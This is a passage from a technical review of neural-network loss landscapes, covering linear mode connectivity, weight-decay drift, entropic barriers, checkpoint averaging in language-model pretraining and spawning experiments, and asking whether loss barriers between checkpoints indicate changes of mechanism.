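where L is the training loss, λ the strength of the weight decay and ‖θ‖² the sum of the squared weights. Gradient descent with very small steps never increases this total. If the run reaches weights θ₀ that fit the data exactly, the total there is λ‖θ₀‖², so the training loss can never exceed that amount afterwards. For λ = 0.0001 and a squared norm of 1,000, the limit is 0.1. Musat uses this to prove that the run stays as close as one likes to the set of zero-loss solutions if λ is small enough.

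Real training takes larger steps and uses random batches, so its loss can spike. A log of the training loss will usually show whether it did. If the earlier checkpoint was saved before the network fitted its data, the path begins at high loss and the argument does not apply.

Mode connectivity cannot distinguish two checkpoints that both fit the data, and only measuring the loss along the straight line between them can. The result depends on how much the low-loss region bends between the checkpoints, which may have little to do with how much the mechanism changed.

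### Slow drift under weight decay

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, describe in more detail how a network could move through this region. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as its steps become infinitely small:

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

Here F is the training loss and w the weights. The term −∇F pushes the weights towards lower loss, while −λw pulls them towards zero. When λ is small, the two terms act on very different timescales.

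Weight decay has little effect in the fast phase. Boursier and colleagues prove that, over any fixed period, the run gets closer to one without weight decay as the weight decay coefficient λ shrinks. In this phase the run approaches a manifold of critical points of the loss F, a smooth surface where the gradient of F is zero.

On that surface the gradient of the loss is zero, so weight decay drives the motion. The loss counteracts the part of weight decay that would take the weights off the surface, so they move along it in the direction that shrinks their norm fastest. This slow phase takes time of order 1/λ, so halving the weight decay roughly doubles its length. Boursier and colleagues prove that, with time measured in units of 1/λ, the run converges to this motion as λ approaches zero. If the motion settles at a strict local minimum of the norm on the surface, the run with small λ ends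 close to that minimum.

A small change to the two-feature model shows how such a drift can replace one mechanism with another. Let the second feature equal 2c in training, and let the first still equal c. The solutions now satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, which is a straight line in weight space. Suppose the fast phase ends at (1, 0), where the model uses only the first feature. The smallest weights on the line are (0.2, 0.4), and weight decay moves the model there:

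w₁ ≈ 0.2 + 0.8e^(−λt)

By the end, the second feature supplies 80 per cent of the output. The loss with the first feature randomised falls from 2 to 0.08, while the training loss stays close to zero and there is no barrier between any two checkpoints. If λ is 0.001, the model takes less than one unit of time to fit the data and about 700 units to get halfway through the drift. On a logarithmic time axis, the smooth decline in the randomised loss looks like a long plateau followed by a drop.

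Musat trained a similar model, with two weights, on the single example 1 + 1 = 2. The weights started at (−1, 1) and within 10 steps reached about (0, 2), where the training loss is nearly zero and the model doubles the second number and ignores the first. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moved the weights to about (1, 1), where the model adds any two numbers correctly. The path between these two points is a straight line of zero training loss. If the test numbers come from a standard normal distribution, the expected test loss falls from 2 to 0 along this path.

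### What the theory covers

Boursier and colleagues assume that the loss is smooth and that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay. They also assume that the critical points near the end of the fast phase form a smooth surface of constant dimension, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction off this surface. Every point on the surface is then a local minimum, and the loss gradient pushes a slightly displaced network back towards the surface.

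These conditions hold in linear regression but not in much of deep learning practice. ReLU networks are not smooth. A classifier that separates its training examples perfectly can always lower its cross-entropy loss by making its weights larger, so without weight decay the weights grow without bound. Most experiments on grokking in modular arithmetic train classifiers of this kind. The theory also cannot explain grokking without weight decay, which others have observed in classification, as Boursier and colleagues note.

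They also prove nothing about test loss. Smaller weights often go with better generalisation, but they may not in a particular run.

Experiments suggest that the account holds in more cases than the proofs cover. Boursier and colleagues trained a model to fill in a 20 × 20 table from half of its entries. The true table had rank 3, meaning that it was a sum of three simple patterns, but the model could use up to ten. It fitted the known entries almost at once, using many patterns. Much later, all but three of these patterns faded towards zero, and the remaining three came to match the true ones. The researchers saw a similar drift in a ReLU network with 100 neurons, which first fitted ten points with a complicated curve and only later with a much simpler one.

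Musat tested the idea on small ReLU networks learning modular addition with squared error. At each step, Musat compared the actual update with the direction that shrinks the weights fastest without raising the training loss. The two matched most closely while the networks were grokking. This is good evidence that slow drift is part of grokking, at least with squared error.

None of these experiments measured a straight-line barrier. In linear regression the solutions form a flat surface, so a straight line between two of them has no barrier, but in most networks the surface is curved. For example, if f(x) = w₁w₂x and the target is x, the solutions lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Starting from (4, 0.25), weight decay moves the model along this curve towards (1, 1), and the model computes f(x) = x the whole way. Halfway along the straight line between those two points, however, the weights are (2.5,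 0.625) and the output is about 1.56x. With squared error and inputs x = ±1, the barrier is 0.32.

The drift that Boursier and colleagues describe can change a mechanism without a barrier, as in the two-feature model, or produce a barrier when the mechanism hasn't changed. Rescaling can produce such a barrier within one run, even if every neuron keeps its role. Before interpreting a barrier between two checkpoints, researchers should therefore check whether the balance of weights between layers has shifted.

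### Entropic barriers

Low-loss paths may connect nearly all solutions, but ordinary training does not move along them from one solution to another. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) argue that changes in curvature hold it back.

They illustrate this with a particle in a valley. The position along the valley is y, the position across it is x, and the height is

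V(x, y) = ½g(y)x²

The floor of the valley is flat, but g(y) makes the walls steeper in some places than in others. Random noise of strength T keeps knocking the particle off the floor. Each time the walls push it back, they also push it slightly towards places where they are less steep. Averaged over many such knocks, the effect is the same as that of a hill of height

½T ln g(y)

(Di Carlo and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, which does not affect their argument.) If the walls are four times as steep in the middle of the valley as at the ends, the particle spends half as much time at a typical point in the middle, even though the floor is level. Such a region of higher curvature is called an entropic barrier. The effect disappears without noise.

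The noise in SGD comes from training on random batches. Its strength is approximately proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and used AutoNEB to find low-loss paths between them. The loss on these paths was nearly flat and often lower than at the endpoints. Curvature rose sharply away from the endpoints, both in the steepest direction and summed over all directions.

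They then placed networks at points along a path and trained them further, moving each network back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps of SGD. The networks drifted towards the nearer endpoint, even where this raised the loss slightly. They drifted faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as expected if noise causes the force. This is fairly convincing evidence for the mechanism, since a slope in the loss alone would not explain why the networks moved towards higher loss.

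The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training. When the networks were not repeatedly returned to the path, they moved off it in other directions, so this does not show that they would have gone back to an endpoint. Di Carlo and colleagues also acknowledge that AutoNEB finds only some of the possible paths, and others might be less sharply curved. They describe the barriers as making a crossing very unlikely but not impossible.

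In spawning experiments, ResNet-20 networks separated after k epochs. As k increased, the loss barrier on the straight line between the final networks fell quickly, but a bump in curvature persisted for larger k. A larger ResNet on CIFAR-100 behaved similarly. Two networks can therefore pass the usual test for linear connectivity and still have a region between them that noisy training tends to avoid.

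This is a good reason to measure curvature as well as loss between two checkpoints. The largest curvature can be estimated without computing the full matrix of second derivatives, so this is feasible even for large networks. A bump in curvature would suggest that noise alone is unlikely to carry the network straight from one checkpoint to the other. The run might still have gone around the bump, or weight decay might have pushed it across.

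The link between entropic barriers and mechanisms is more speculative. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that entropic barriers may separate solutions that generalise from solutions that overfit, but they did not test which features their networks use. In the two-feature model, curvature is the same everywhere, so the mechanism changes with neither a loss barrier nor an entropic one. Curvature can also vary while the function stays the same, as it does along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, where the largest curvature falls from about 32 at (4, 0.25) to 4 at (1, 1).

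## Whether ordinary runs show barriers between their own checkpoints

A barrier across a transition is evidence about that transition only if checkpoints with no transition between them, but equally far apart, usually lack one. Suppose 90 per cent of pairs that span a change of mechanism have a barrier, and that we put the chance of a change at 50 per cent before measuring. If only 10 per cent of other pairs have a barrier, finding one raises that chance to 90 per cent. If 80 per cent of other pairs have one, the chance rises only to 53 per cent.

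If a barrier marks a different mechanism, barriers should be rare during uneventful stretches of training. If barriers come mostly from the geometry of weight space, they should appear between any two checkpoints that are far enough apart, whatever the model was learning. Either result is compatible with the view that mechanisms can change without a barrier.

### From initial to final weights

Researchers first interpolated within a run to find out whether training has to get past obstacles such as poor local minima, not to detect a change of mechanism. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) measured the training loss along the straight line from a network's random initial weights to its final weights. In seven models, including image classifiers and a language model, the loss fell along nearly the whole line in a smooth,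 roughly convex curve. For one network they also tested 200 points in the first hundredth of the line and 200 in the last, and found no bumps. But a convolutional network had a wide, shallow barrier near its initial weights, and a generative model had a poor local minimum on the line, which training had gone around.

They reproduced most of this with a model that has only two weights and outputs w₁w₂x, with a target of 1 at x = 1. On the line from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), the squared error falls from 0.98 to 0 without rising. But the line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through (0, 0), where the error is 1, even though both ends compute f(x) = x. A steady fall in error on the line from the initial weights to a solution therefore doesn't rule out barriers between good solutions, even ones that compute the same function.

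*Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Lucas, Bae and colleagues, 2021) tested how reliably the loss falls along this line. It measured the largest rise in loss from any point on the line to any later point, so a loss that stays high and drops only at the end counts as no rise. The table covers two-layer image classifiers that reached a training loss below 0.1 and gives the percentage whose loss rose somewhere on the line. Some percentages come from only four networks.

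| Optimiser | BatchNorm | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.1 | Rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83 |
| SGD | no | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Adam | yes | 17 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Adam | no | 0 | 0 | none trained | none trained |

On CIFAR-10, the largest rise averaged 0.016 with SGD and 0.626 with Adam, and rises were 3.2 times as common with Adam. The networks with rises were not noticeably harder to train.

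Lucas and colleagues found that these rises were more likely in networks that had moved further from their initial weights, and never occurred in those that had moved only a short way. As s goes from 0 to 1, a network's output for a given input traces a path that ends at the target. They also prove that if this path turns through less than 90 degrees in total, the squared error cannot rise along it. In practice, larger movements in weight space were associated with more turning. Switching from SGD to Adam partway through training increased both without a significant spike in the training loss, so a change of optimiser can greatly alter the line without visibly disturbing the loss curve.

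Lucas and colleagues also measured the loss along lines to the same final weights from random starting points unrelated to the run. The loss behaved much as it did on the line from the real starting point. This suggests that the loss along such a line depends mainly on the landscape around the final weights and is weak evidence of what happened during training.

Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, changed one training choice at a time for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, usually averaging over ten runs. With standard settings, the test loss stayed flat along most of the line and dropped near the end. The table lists some of their changes.

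| Change to training | Test loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from weights pretrained on ImageNet | no barrier | better |
| Use less training data | no barrier | worse |
| Remove BatchNorm | no barrier | worse |
| Use more weight decay | plateau | worse |
| Fix the learning rate at 0.01 | plateau | better than at other fixed rates |
| Pretrain some blocks of layers but not others | barrier, plateau or neither | often worse |

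They conclude that the shape of the loss along the line does not reliably indicate test accuracy. They also found exceptions to the link with distance travelled. The loss fell steadily for networks trained at fixed learning rates of 0.1 and 0.001 but not at 0.01, although a network should move furthest at the highest rate. Without weight decay, some random seeds produced a barrier and others did not, so a single run cannot establish what is normal for a given set-up.

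Interpolating from random weights gives only indirect evidence about changes of mechanism, because an untrained network has no mechanism to lose. But it shows that the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and data can each create or remove a loss barrier.

### From later checkpoints to the final weights

The most useful base rates come from *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (Frankle, 2020), which repeats the original experiment on newer networks and then starts from later points in training. Frankle saved checkpoints throughout each run and measured test loss at 100 points on the line from each checkpoint to the final weights, using three random seeds. The barriers below are increases in test loss along that line, so an early checkpoint's worse performance cannot produce one by itself.

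| Network and data | Iterations in the run | Barriers begin at about | Barriers end after about | End as share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 62,560 | 16 | 8,000 | 13% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 62,560 | 16 | 2,000 | 3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 112,590 | 256 | 50,000 | 44% |

A small fully connected network on handwritten digits had no barriers at any stage.

These were ordinary training runs, not chosen for a sudden gain in ability. For ResNet-50, a barrier separated the final weights from checkpoints taken over more than two fifths of the run. If such a network made a sudden gain at iteration 20,000, a barrier would very probably separate the final network from checkpoints taken both just before the gain and just after it.

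Frankle did not test which features the networks used, so they may change mechanism in early training even when their accuracy improves smoothly, as a defender of the first view could argue. But if mechanisms change throughout the first 44 per cent of a run, we cannot use a barrier to the final weights to identify one transition within that period. Comparing checkpoints from shortly before and shortly after the transition would be more informative.

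### Learning-rate restarts

Gotmare and colleagues compared checkpoints within two runs of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 that differed in their learning-rate schedules. In one run, the rate repeatedly fell from 0.05 to almost zero and then jumped back. Each cycle was twice as long as the one before, so cycles ended at epochs 10, 30, 70 and 150. In the other run, the rate started at 0.05 and dropped by a factor of five at epochs 60 and 150.

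In the run with restarts, training loss rose well above its value at both endpoints on the lines between the checkpoints at epochs 30 and 150 and at epochs 70 and 150. In the run without restarts, none of the three tested pairs of checkpoints had a barrier, not even the one at least 100 epochs apart. Training loss fell almost linearly from the earlier checkpoint to the later one in each pair.

So the same network trained on the same data can have barriers between its checkpoints or not, depending on the learning rate schedule. But the number of epochs is a poor measure of how far the weights moved, and the run with restarts may have moved them much further because it kept returning to a high learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues found that a high learning rate can also change which features a network relies on, so we cannot be sure that the mechanism stayed the same.

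Other researchers had suggested that restarts work by letting a network move from one local minimum to another. To test this, Gotmare and colleagues mapped the loss on a plane through the networks from epochs 70 and 150 and the bend of a low-loss curve between them. Neither network was at a true local minimum, and the two did not seem to lie in different basins. The straight-line definition would put them in different basins, so Gotmare and colleagues must be using "basin" more loosely, perhaps to mean valleys with no low route between them. They conclude that the run passes over barriers but that their results do not support the explanation that it moves between minima.

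The networks on the line between the two had higher training loss than either endpoint but lower validation loss on held-out images. Since they generalised better than both endpoints, it would be odd to infer a new mechanism from the training-loss barrier.

### Where in the network a barrier lies

Interpolating all the weights at once doesn't show which layers cause a barrier. In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) took two trained networks, A and B, and replaced only one layer of A at a time with the average of that layer in both. They defined a layer's barrier as the loss of the resulting network minus the mean loss of A and B.

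For two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from the same initial weights, averaging the weights in every layer gave a barrier of 2.3 by the end of training. That is about ln 10, the loss of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. Averaging any single layer gave at most 0.2. Adilova and colleagues then averaged growing groups of layers. Averaging the first five layers gave a barrier of 0.2 or 0.3, depending on which network supplied the rest, and averaging the last four gave 0.2. Averaging the first eleven gave 2.1. They conclude that the middle layers cause the barrier.

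No single layer in these networks had much of a barrier. Averaging several layers at once raised the loss, which means the barrier depends on how the layers fit together, so we can't find a new mechanism in these networks by looking for the layer with the barrier.

Part of the explanation is that the output of a network without non-linearities is linear in the weights of any one layer if the other layers stay fixed. With squared error, the loss is then convex along a line that changes only that layer. Adilova and colleagues prove this for any depth. Convexity doesn't guarantee a low loss along the line, because the far end is a hybrid with one layer from B and the rest from A, which may work badly. For the solutions (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) of the model w₁w₂x, averaging both weights gave an error of 0.32. Averaging only the first weight gives 0.14 if the second is 0.25, but 2.25 if the second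 is 1, which is much worse than averaging both.

The choice of network to modify also mattered in vision transformers. In a small 12-layer language model, most single layers had no barrier. But when the first and last layers shared their weights, averaging the last layer did as much damage as averaging the whole network.

These experiments compare separately trained copies, not checkpoints of one run. Within a run, Vlaar and Frankle moved one block of layers at a time from its initial to its final weights, keeping the other blocks at their final weights. Some blocks had barriers and others did not, even when the loss only plateaued along the line for the whole network. Interpolating layer by layer between checkpoints could therefore reveal changes that don't show up when all layers move together, but interpreting these barriers would require base rates, as with any other barrier.

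### Averaging checkpoints during language-model pretraining

Language-model developers often average checkpoints from a single run because the average performs better than the latest checkpoint alone. They rarely measure barriers between the checkpoints, but an average that outperforms every checkpoint in it is good evidence that there is no barrier at the averaged weights.

In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance averaged checkpoints from the pre-training of models with up to 200 billion parameters. The learning rate rose briefly, stayed constant for most of training, and then decayed. Averaging checkpoints from the constant phase raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion parameters and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion.

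They explain the gain by approximating the loss near a minimum as a quadratic bowl. For two checkpoints A and B, their calculation reduces to

½ [L(A) + L(B)] − L(midpoint) = ⅛ dᵀHd

where d is the difference between the two sets of weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The right-hand side is the curvature along the line times the squared distance, divided by eight. At a high learning rate, a run bounces between the walls of a valley, so checkpoints lie on different sides of it and their average is nearer the floor. Once the learning rate has decayed, they lie close together and averaging changes little.

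Averaging also imitates a lower learning rate, a connection that *WSM* (2025) develops in theory. If three successive updates u₁, u₂ and u₃ each produce a checkpoint, starting from weights θ₀, the average of the three checkpoints is

θ₀ + u₁ + ⅔u₂ + ⅓u₃

so later updates count for less, as they would if the learning rate were falling.

Later work mostly agrees that averaging checkpoints helps more when the learning rate is high. Nvidia's report on *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes benchmark gains of 2 to 4 points while the learning rate was constant, and much smaller gains during the final decay, from 20 to 25 trillion tokens. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) and *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026) both cite earlier evidence for the same pattern. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), averaging the last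 four checkpoints at a constant learning rate worked about equally well when they were spaced five times as far apart.

Averaging checkpoints works less well early in training. Li and colleagues found that, at 204 billion tokens, averaging ten checkpoints spaced 16 billion tokens apart, or six spaced 32 billion apart, gave a worse model than the latest checkpoint. The group of six went back to about 44 billion tokens. This doesn't prove there was a barrier, because an average that includes a much weaker early model could have a lower loss than the mean of the checkpoints' losses and still be worse than the latest checkpoint. The wider spacings caught up as training continued.

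Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, measured barriers directly in language models with 60 to 350 million parameters. Barriers between consecutive checkpoints, such as those from steps 1,000 and 2,000, shrank as training proceeded. Barriers between models trained by different methods grew, and ranged from about 2 to 8. But they used the mean-based formula, which counts half of any improvement in loss between the two checkpoints as a barrier. Models improve fastest early in training, so early barriers would look larger even if the landscape were the same throughout. They also trained only one model per method at each size.

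Neighbouring checkpoints therefore seem to be close to linearly connected from well into the constant phase until the end of training. Language models presumably gain some abilities during that time, and if so, they can gain them without a barrier between neighbouring checkpoints. None of these papers checked whether any mechanism changed. Averaging ten checkpoints also does not measure the loss along the line between each pair.

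### Matched controls

Interpreting a barrier across a transition requires comparing it with barriers between other pairs of checkpoints from the same run, at the same learning rate and the same distance apart in weight space. Matching pairs by training steps is not enough, because a network can move much further in 1,000 steps at one stage than at another. In the quadratic approximation, a barrier appears when the curvature along the line between two checkpoints is negative, and its height grows with the square of the distance. With the same curvature, a pair twice as far apart would have a barrier four times as high, even with no difference in what the networks had learned.

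One way to check an ordinary run for barriers is to compute the barrier between checkpoints a fixed distance apart, all along the run. If barriers are high throughout early training and fall steadily, as Frankle's results suggest they often do, the barrier across a transition is evidence of a change of mechanism only if it stands out from that trend. Both checkpoints should come from the same phase of the schedule, since a restart or a drop in the learning rate between them could alter the barrier. For networks with BatchNorm, one should also recompute the saved statistics for each mixture of the two checkpoints' weights, as Lucas and colleagues did.

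*Learned, Then Lost* measures both the barrier and the distance between checkpoints relative to their typical values between runs with different seeds, so the two can be compared. If a pair is a tenth as far apart as two seeds usually are but has half the usual barrier, distance alone is a poor explanation for the barrier. Moving a checkpoint the same distance in a random direction gives another baseline, but one that is very easy to exceed. Adilova and colleagues found that networks tolerated random changes to a layer much better than equally large changes towards another trained network.

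Some controls must come from separate runs that never go through the transition. If barriers in those runs are just as high at the same stage of training and the same distance between checkpoints, the transition did not cause the barriers. Changing the weight decay to prevent the transition would be a poor choice, because Vlaar and Frankle found that weight decay by itself changes the loss along the interpolation line. Removing the examples that teach the new skill is probably better, but data also affects that loss, so the checkpoint pairs would still need to match in distance. Each kind of run needs several seeds, because a barrier can appear with one seed and not with another.

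Matching the endpoints' performance also helps. Lin and Wang matched theirs by test accuracy, which is possible for two branches of a run. Checkpoints on either side of a jump in test accuracy can't be matched this way, but they can have equal training loss.

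## When training noise stops changing the region a run ends in

Interpolating between checkpoints from before and after a transition compares two stages of one run. A spawning experiment compares two endings of a run that split partway through, and so dates the moment from which the copies end up linearly connected. Frankle and colleagues carry it out as follows:

1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
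2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, giving each the examples in its own random order and with its own random distortions of the images.
4. Mix the two finished networks at 30 evenly spaced points and measure the barrier in classification error.
5. Repeat with other values of k.

The random orders and distortions are the training noise. If k is the last step of the run, the copies are identical and have no barrier between them, so the barrier must disappear at some value of k. After that step, the noise still affects the final weights, but the copies always end up linearly connected, so the region the run ends in no longer depends on the noise.

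From step k on, training noise no longer changes the region a run ends in. This does not by itself indicate a change of mechanism at step k, because the experiment never compares the network before that step with the network after it.

### How early image classifiers settle

Of the networks that Frankle and colleagues tested, only LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, had settled before training began. When copies of a larger network were trained separately from step 0, the error along the straight line between the finished copies rose to the level of random guessing. The table shows when each larger network settled, judged by test error.

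| Network and data | Settled at | Share of run | Test error then | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | iteration 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | iteration 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the result by itself. Frankle and colleagues checked this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by training every pair of copies for a full-length run after the split, with the learning-rate schedule restarted. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original runs.

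The point at which training noise stops changing the region a run ends in is less certain for ImageNet. Judged by training error, ResNet-50 reached that point later, and Inception-v3 did not reach it at any of the steps tested.

A run can settle well before the straight line from its current weights to its final weights is free of barriers. VGG-16 settled 1.5 per cent of the way through training, but when Frankle interpolated from checkpoints to the final weights, barriers persisted until about 13 per cent. For ResNet-50 the figures are 20 and 44 per cent. The comparison is rough because one experiment measured error and the other loss. A run can settle first because two copies that split from the same checkpoint can follow the same bend in a valley and finish close together, while the straight line from that checkpoint to either finish crosses higher ground.

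The copies seem to stay in the same region as they train. Once ResNet-20 had settled, its copies were generally linearly connected at every later epoch, including the last. The finished copies were still far apart in weight space, separated by more than half the distance between a run's initial and final weights.

The learning rate also affects whether copies stay connected. Altıntaş and colleagues used Adam to train pairs of four-layer networks without non-linearities. The barrier between the networks in a pair was about 48 percentage points of test error at a learning rate of 0.005 and only 0.07 at 0.001. In networks with one hidden layer, harder datasets made barriers larger, and so did reusing the same weights across an image, as convolutional networks do.

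### The link to pruning

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a randomly initialised network contains a sparse subnetwork that can reach full accuracy when trained alone. Frankle and colleagues wanted to explain why some sparse subnetworks train well and others do not. They found the subnetworks by iterative magnitude pruning, which trains a network, deletes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their values at an earlier step, and repeats.

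Resetting the weights to step 0 worked for LeNet but not for the standard versions of the larger networks, whose subnetworks ended 2.4 to 3.2 points less accurate than the full networks. Those subnetworks also had not settled at step 0, meaning that training noise could still change the region they ended in. Resetting to a slightly later step solved both problems at about the same point, iteration 500 for ResNet-20 and epoch 5 for ResNet-50. With lower learning rates or a longer warm-up (a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start), the CIFAR-10 subnetworks had settled at step 0 and reached full accuracy.

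This is the best evidence that settling matters for what a network can learn, but it applies only to very sparse networks. A network that keeps most of its weights reaches full accuracy whether or not it has settled. Randomly pruned versions of LeNet also had almost no barriers but were less accurate than the full network, so settling does not guarantee good performance.

### The tangent kernel

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, looked for changes inside the network at the time it settles. They tracked the neural tangent kernel, which measures, for each pair of examples, how much a small training step on one would change the network's output on the other:

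κ(x, x′) = J(x) J(x′)ᵀ

Here J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs for x with respect to every weight. If the kernel stays constant, training only adjusts how the network combines a fixed set of features. A changing kernel means the features are changing.

In ResNet-20, the loss barrier between copies fell almost to zero when they split after two to five epochs. The kernel's rate of change dropped sharply over the same epochs, then levelled off above zero. The pattern was the same at a constant learning rate, so cuts in the learning rate do not explain it.

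Fort and colleagues tested how useful the features were at a given time by training the network normally up to that point, then replacing it with its linear approximation around the current weights and training only that. An approximation built after three or four epochs made less than a third as many errors as one built from the initial weights. But the network needed 30 to 90 epochs of normal training before its approximation could match a network trained normally for all 200.

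So features change fastest as the run settles, at least in these image classifiers. Much of the feature learning happens later, after the final region is determined. The correlation doesn't show that the new features cause the run to settle, since many things change quickly in the first few epochs.

### One controlled change

Training noise disturbs the copies at every step after they split, which makes it hard to tell whether the network was sensitive at the moment of splitting or later. Kwok and colleagues removed this ambiguity by training both copies on the same examples, with the same distortions, in the same order, and changing one copy's weights only once, at a chosen step. Without that change, the two copies finish identical.

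The change is either an extra step along the gradient of one random batch or random noise added to the weights, and its size is set relative to the initial weights. Kwok and colleagues then compare the finished copies in four ways:

- the distance between their weights
- the training-loss barrier, measured as an excess over the chord
- the barrier that remains after weight matching
- Angular CKA, which compares how the last block of each network represents the same 1,000 inputs, and runs from 0 for matching representations to π/2 for unrelated ones.

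At the start of training ResNet-20, changing a single weight by less than the random variation that computing hardware normally introduces was enough to produce a loss barrier. The network became less sensitive very quickly. By step 125 of 25,000 (0.5 per cent of training), the same changes produced much lower barriers. Halfway through training, only changes about a tenth of the size of the initial weights still produced a barrier.

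The point in training at which a run settles into a region depends on the size of the disturbance, so it is misleading to speak of a single such point. Frankle and colleagues report it for ordinary training noise. A network that has settled by their test can still end up in a different region after a larger disturbance.

When this happens also depends on the training settings. A longer warm-up and a wider, shallower network both lowered the barriers, but even together they did not remove them for changes made at the start of training. Adam raised the barriers. The paper's main text describes larger batches as stabilising and weight decay as destabilising, but an appendix describes both the opposite way.

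Weight distance is a poor substitute for measuring the barrier. Distance and barrier height rose together closely for ResNet-20 trained from scratch, but showed little or no correlation in fine-tuned BERT models. In one set of runs, Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned two copies on CIFAR-10, changing one of them near the start of fine-tuning. The copies finished with their weights 39.4 apart when the change was 0.001 per cent of the initial scale and 40.4 apart when it was a thousand times larger, and the barrier was 0.00 in both cases.

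### Whether the copies compute different functions

Two copies may have the same mechanism even if one early weight change caused a barrier between them. If the two neurons in the network that computes f(x) = x both start near zero, a tiny change could determine which neuron handles positive inputs and which handles negative ones. The trained copies could then have a barrier between them even though they compute the same function.

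Reordering the neurons would remove that barrier, so Kwok and colleagues tried weight matching, which searches for such an ordering. It did not lower the barriers between their copies, and they conclude that the copies probably differ in function. They acknowledge that a better search might find an ordering that works. Weight matching is also weakest in this case, because it can get stuck at the order it starts from.

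The representations are better evidence. In both ResNets and BERT models, copies with higher barriers between them had less similar representations. For ResNets, averaging the outputs of the two copies improved test accuracy more when their representations were less similar. Averaging would not help if both copies gave the same answers, so they must have made different mistakes. Vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 did not show the same benefit.

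Different mistakes are weak evidence of different mechanisms, because two networks can rely on the same features and still disagree about a blurred photograph. Kwok and colleagues found some difference in function between their copies, but they did not test the copies on counterfactual data or examine their circuits, so their results don't show whether the mechanisms differ.

Earlier spawning experiments gave mixed results on whether settling makes the copies behave more alike. Frankle and colleagues counted the test images that two copies classify differently. In unpruned networks, they found no relationship between this count and the loss barrier. In heavily pruned ResNet-20 networks, the count fell from about 1,100 images to 350 once the subnetworks had settled. Accuracy also improved, but too little to explain the drop.

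Fort and colleagues did find a relationship between the barrier and disagreement in unpruned networks. They divided the rate at which two copies disagreed by the rate expected if the copies made independent errors. This ratio fell as the barrier fell, and in one analysis it kept falling for copies that split after the barrier had gone. The conflict is hard to explain because both groups used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, though their learning-rate schedules differed in some runs. Either way, copies with no barrier between them still disagree on some images.

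*Learned, Then Lost* applies the same design to language-model pretraining, changing the data instead of the weights. It trains versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters for 9,536 steps. At step 200, one copy gets a different text in one of the 256 rows of its batch, and everything else stays the same. The table compares such pairs with pairs trained from different random seeds. It gives CKA as a similarity, so 1 means matching representations.

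| Pair of models | Barrier | Weight distance | CKA across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same seed, one row changed | 0.148 | 235 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Different seeds | 4.93 | 533 | 0.88 to 0.99 |

The barrier between seeds is 33 times as high, but the representations are only slightly less similar. The paper concludes that different seeds compute nearly the same function in a rotated coordinate system. This suggests that a high barrier between separately trained language models is only weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. It doesn't prove that the mechanisms match, because CKA, the similarity measure, ignores rotations and may miss real differences.

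The changed row also temporarily affected the model's predictions. Fifty steps later, a model trained on a passage predicted it about 0.04 nats better than a model trained on another passage in its place. By the end of training, the difference was too small to detect. Over the same period, the average distance between the weights of changed and unchanged models grew from about 1.4 to 235. It made almost no difference whether the passage was fluent prose or random characters.

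### Longer pretraining and less stable fine-tuning

If runs settled because useful mechanisms were in place, more pretraining should make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 networks on one set of small images and fine-tuned them on another. As expected, later checkpoints generally gave lower barriers.

Language models can show the opposite. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. The last checkpoint led to the highest barriers on two of the five tasks, including QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Accuracy on QNLI after fine-tuning still rose with pretraining, from 84 to 89 to 91 per cent, so the checkpoint that led to the highest barriers also produced the most accurate models.

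Results for OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, were similar. Fine-tuning it on mathematics problems produced higher barriers when starting from later checkpoints, the last of which had been trained on 3 trillion tokens (word fragments). A vision transformer with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the version without it.

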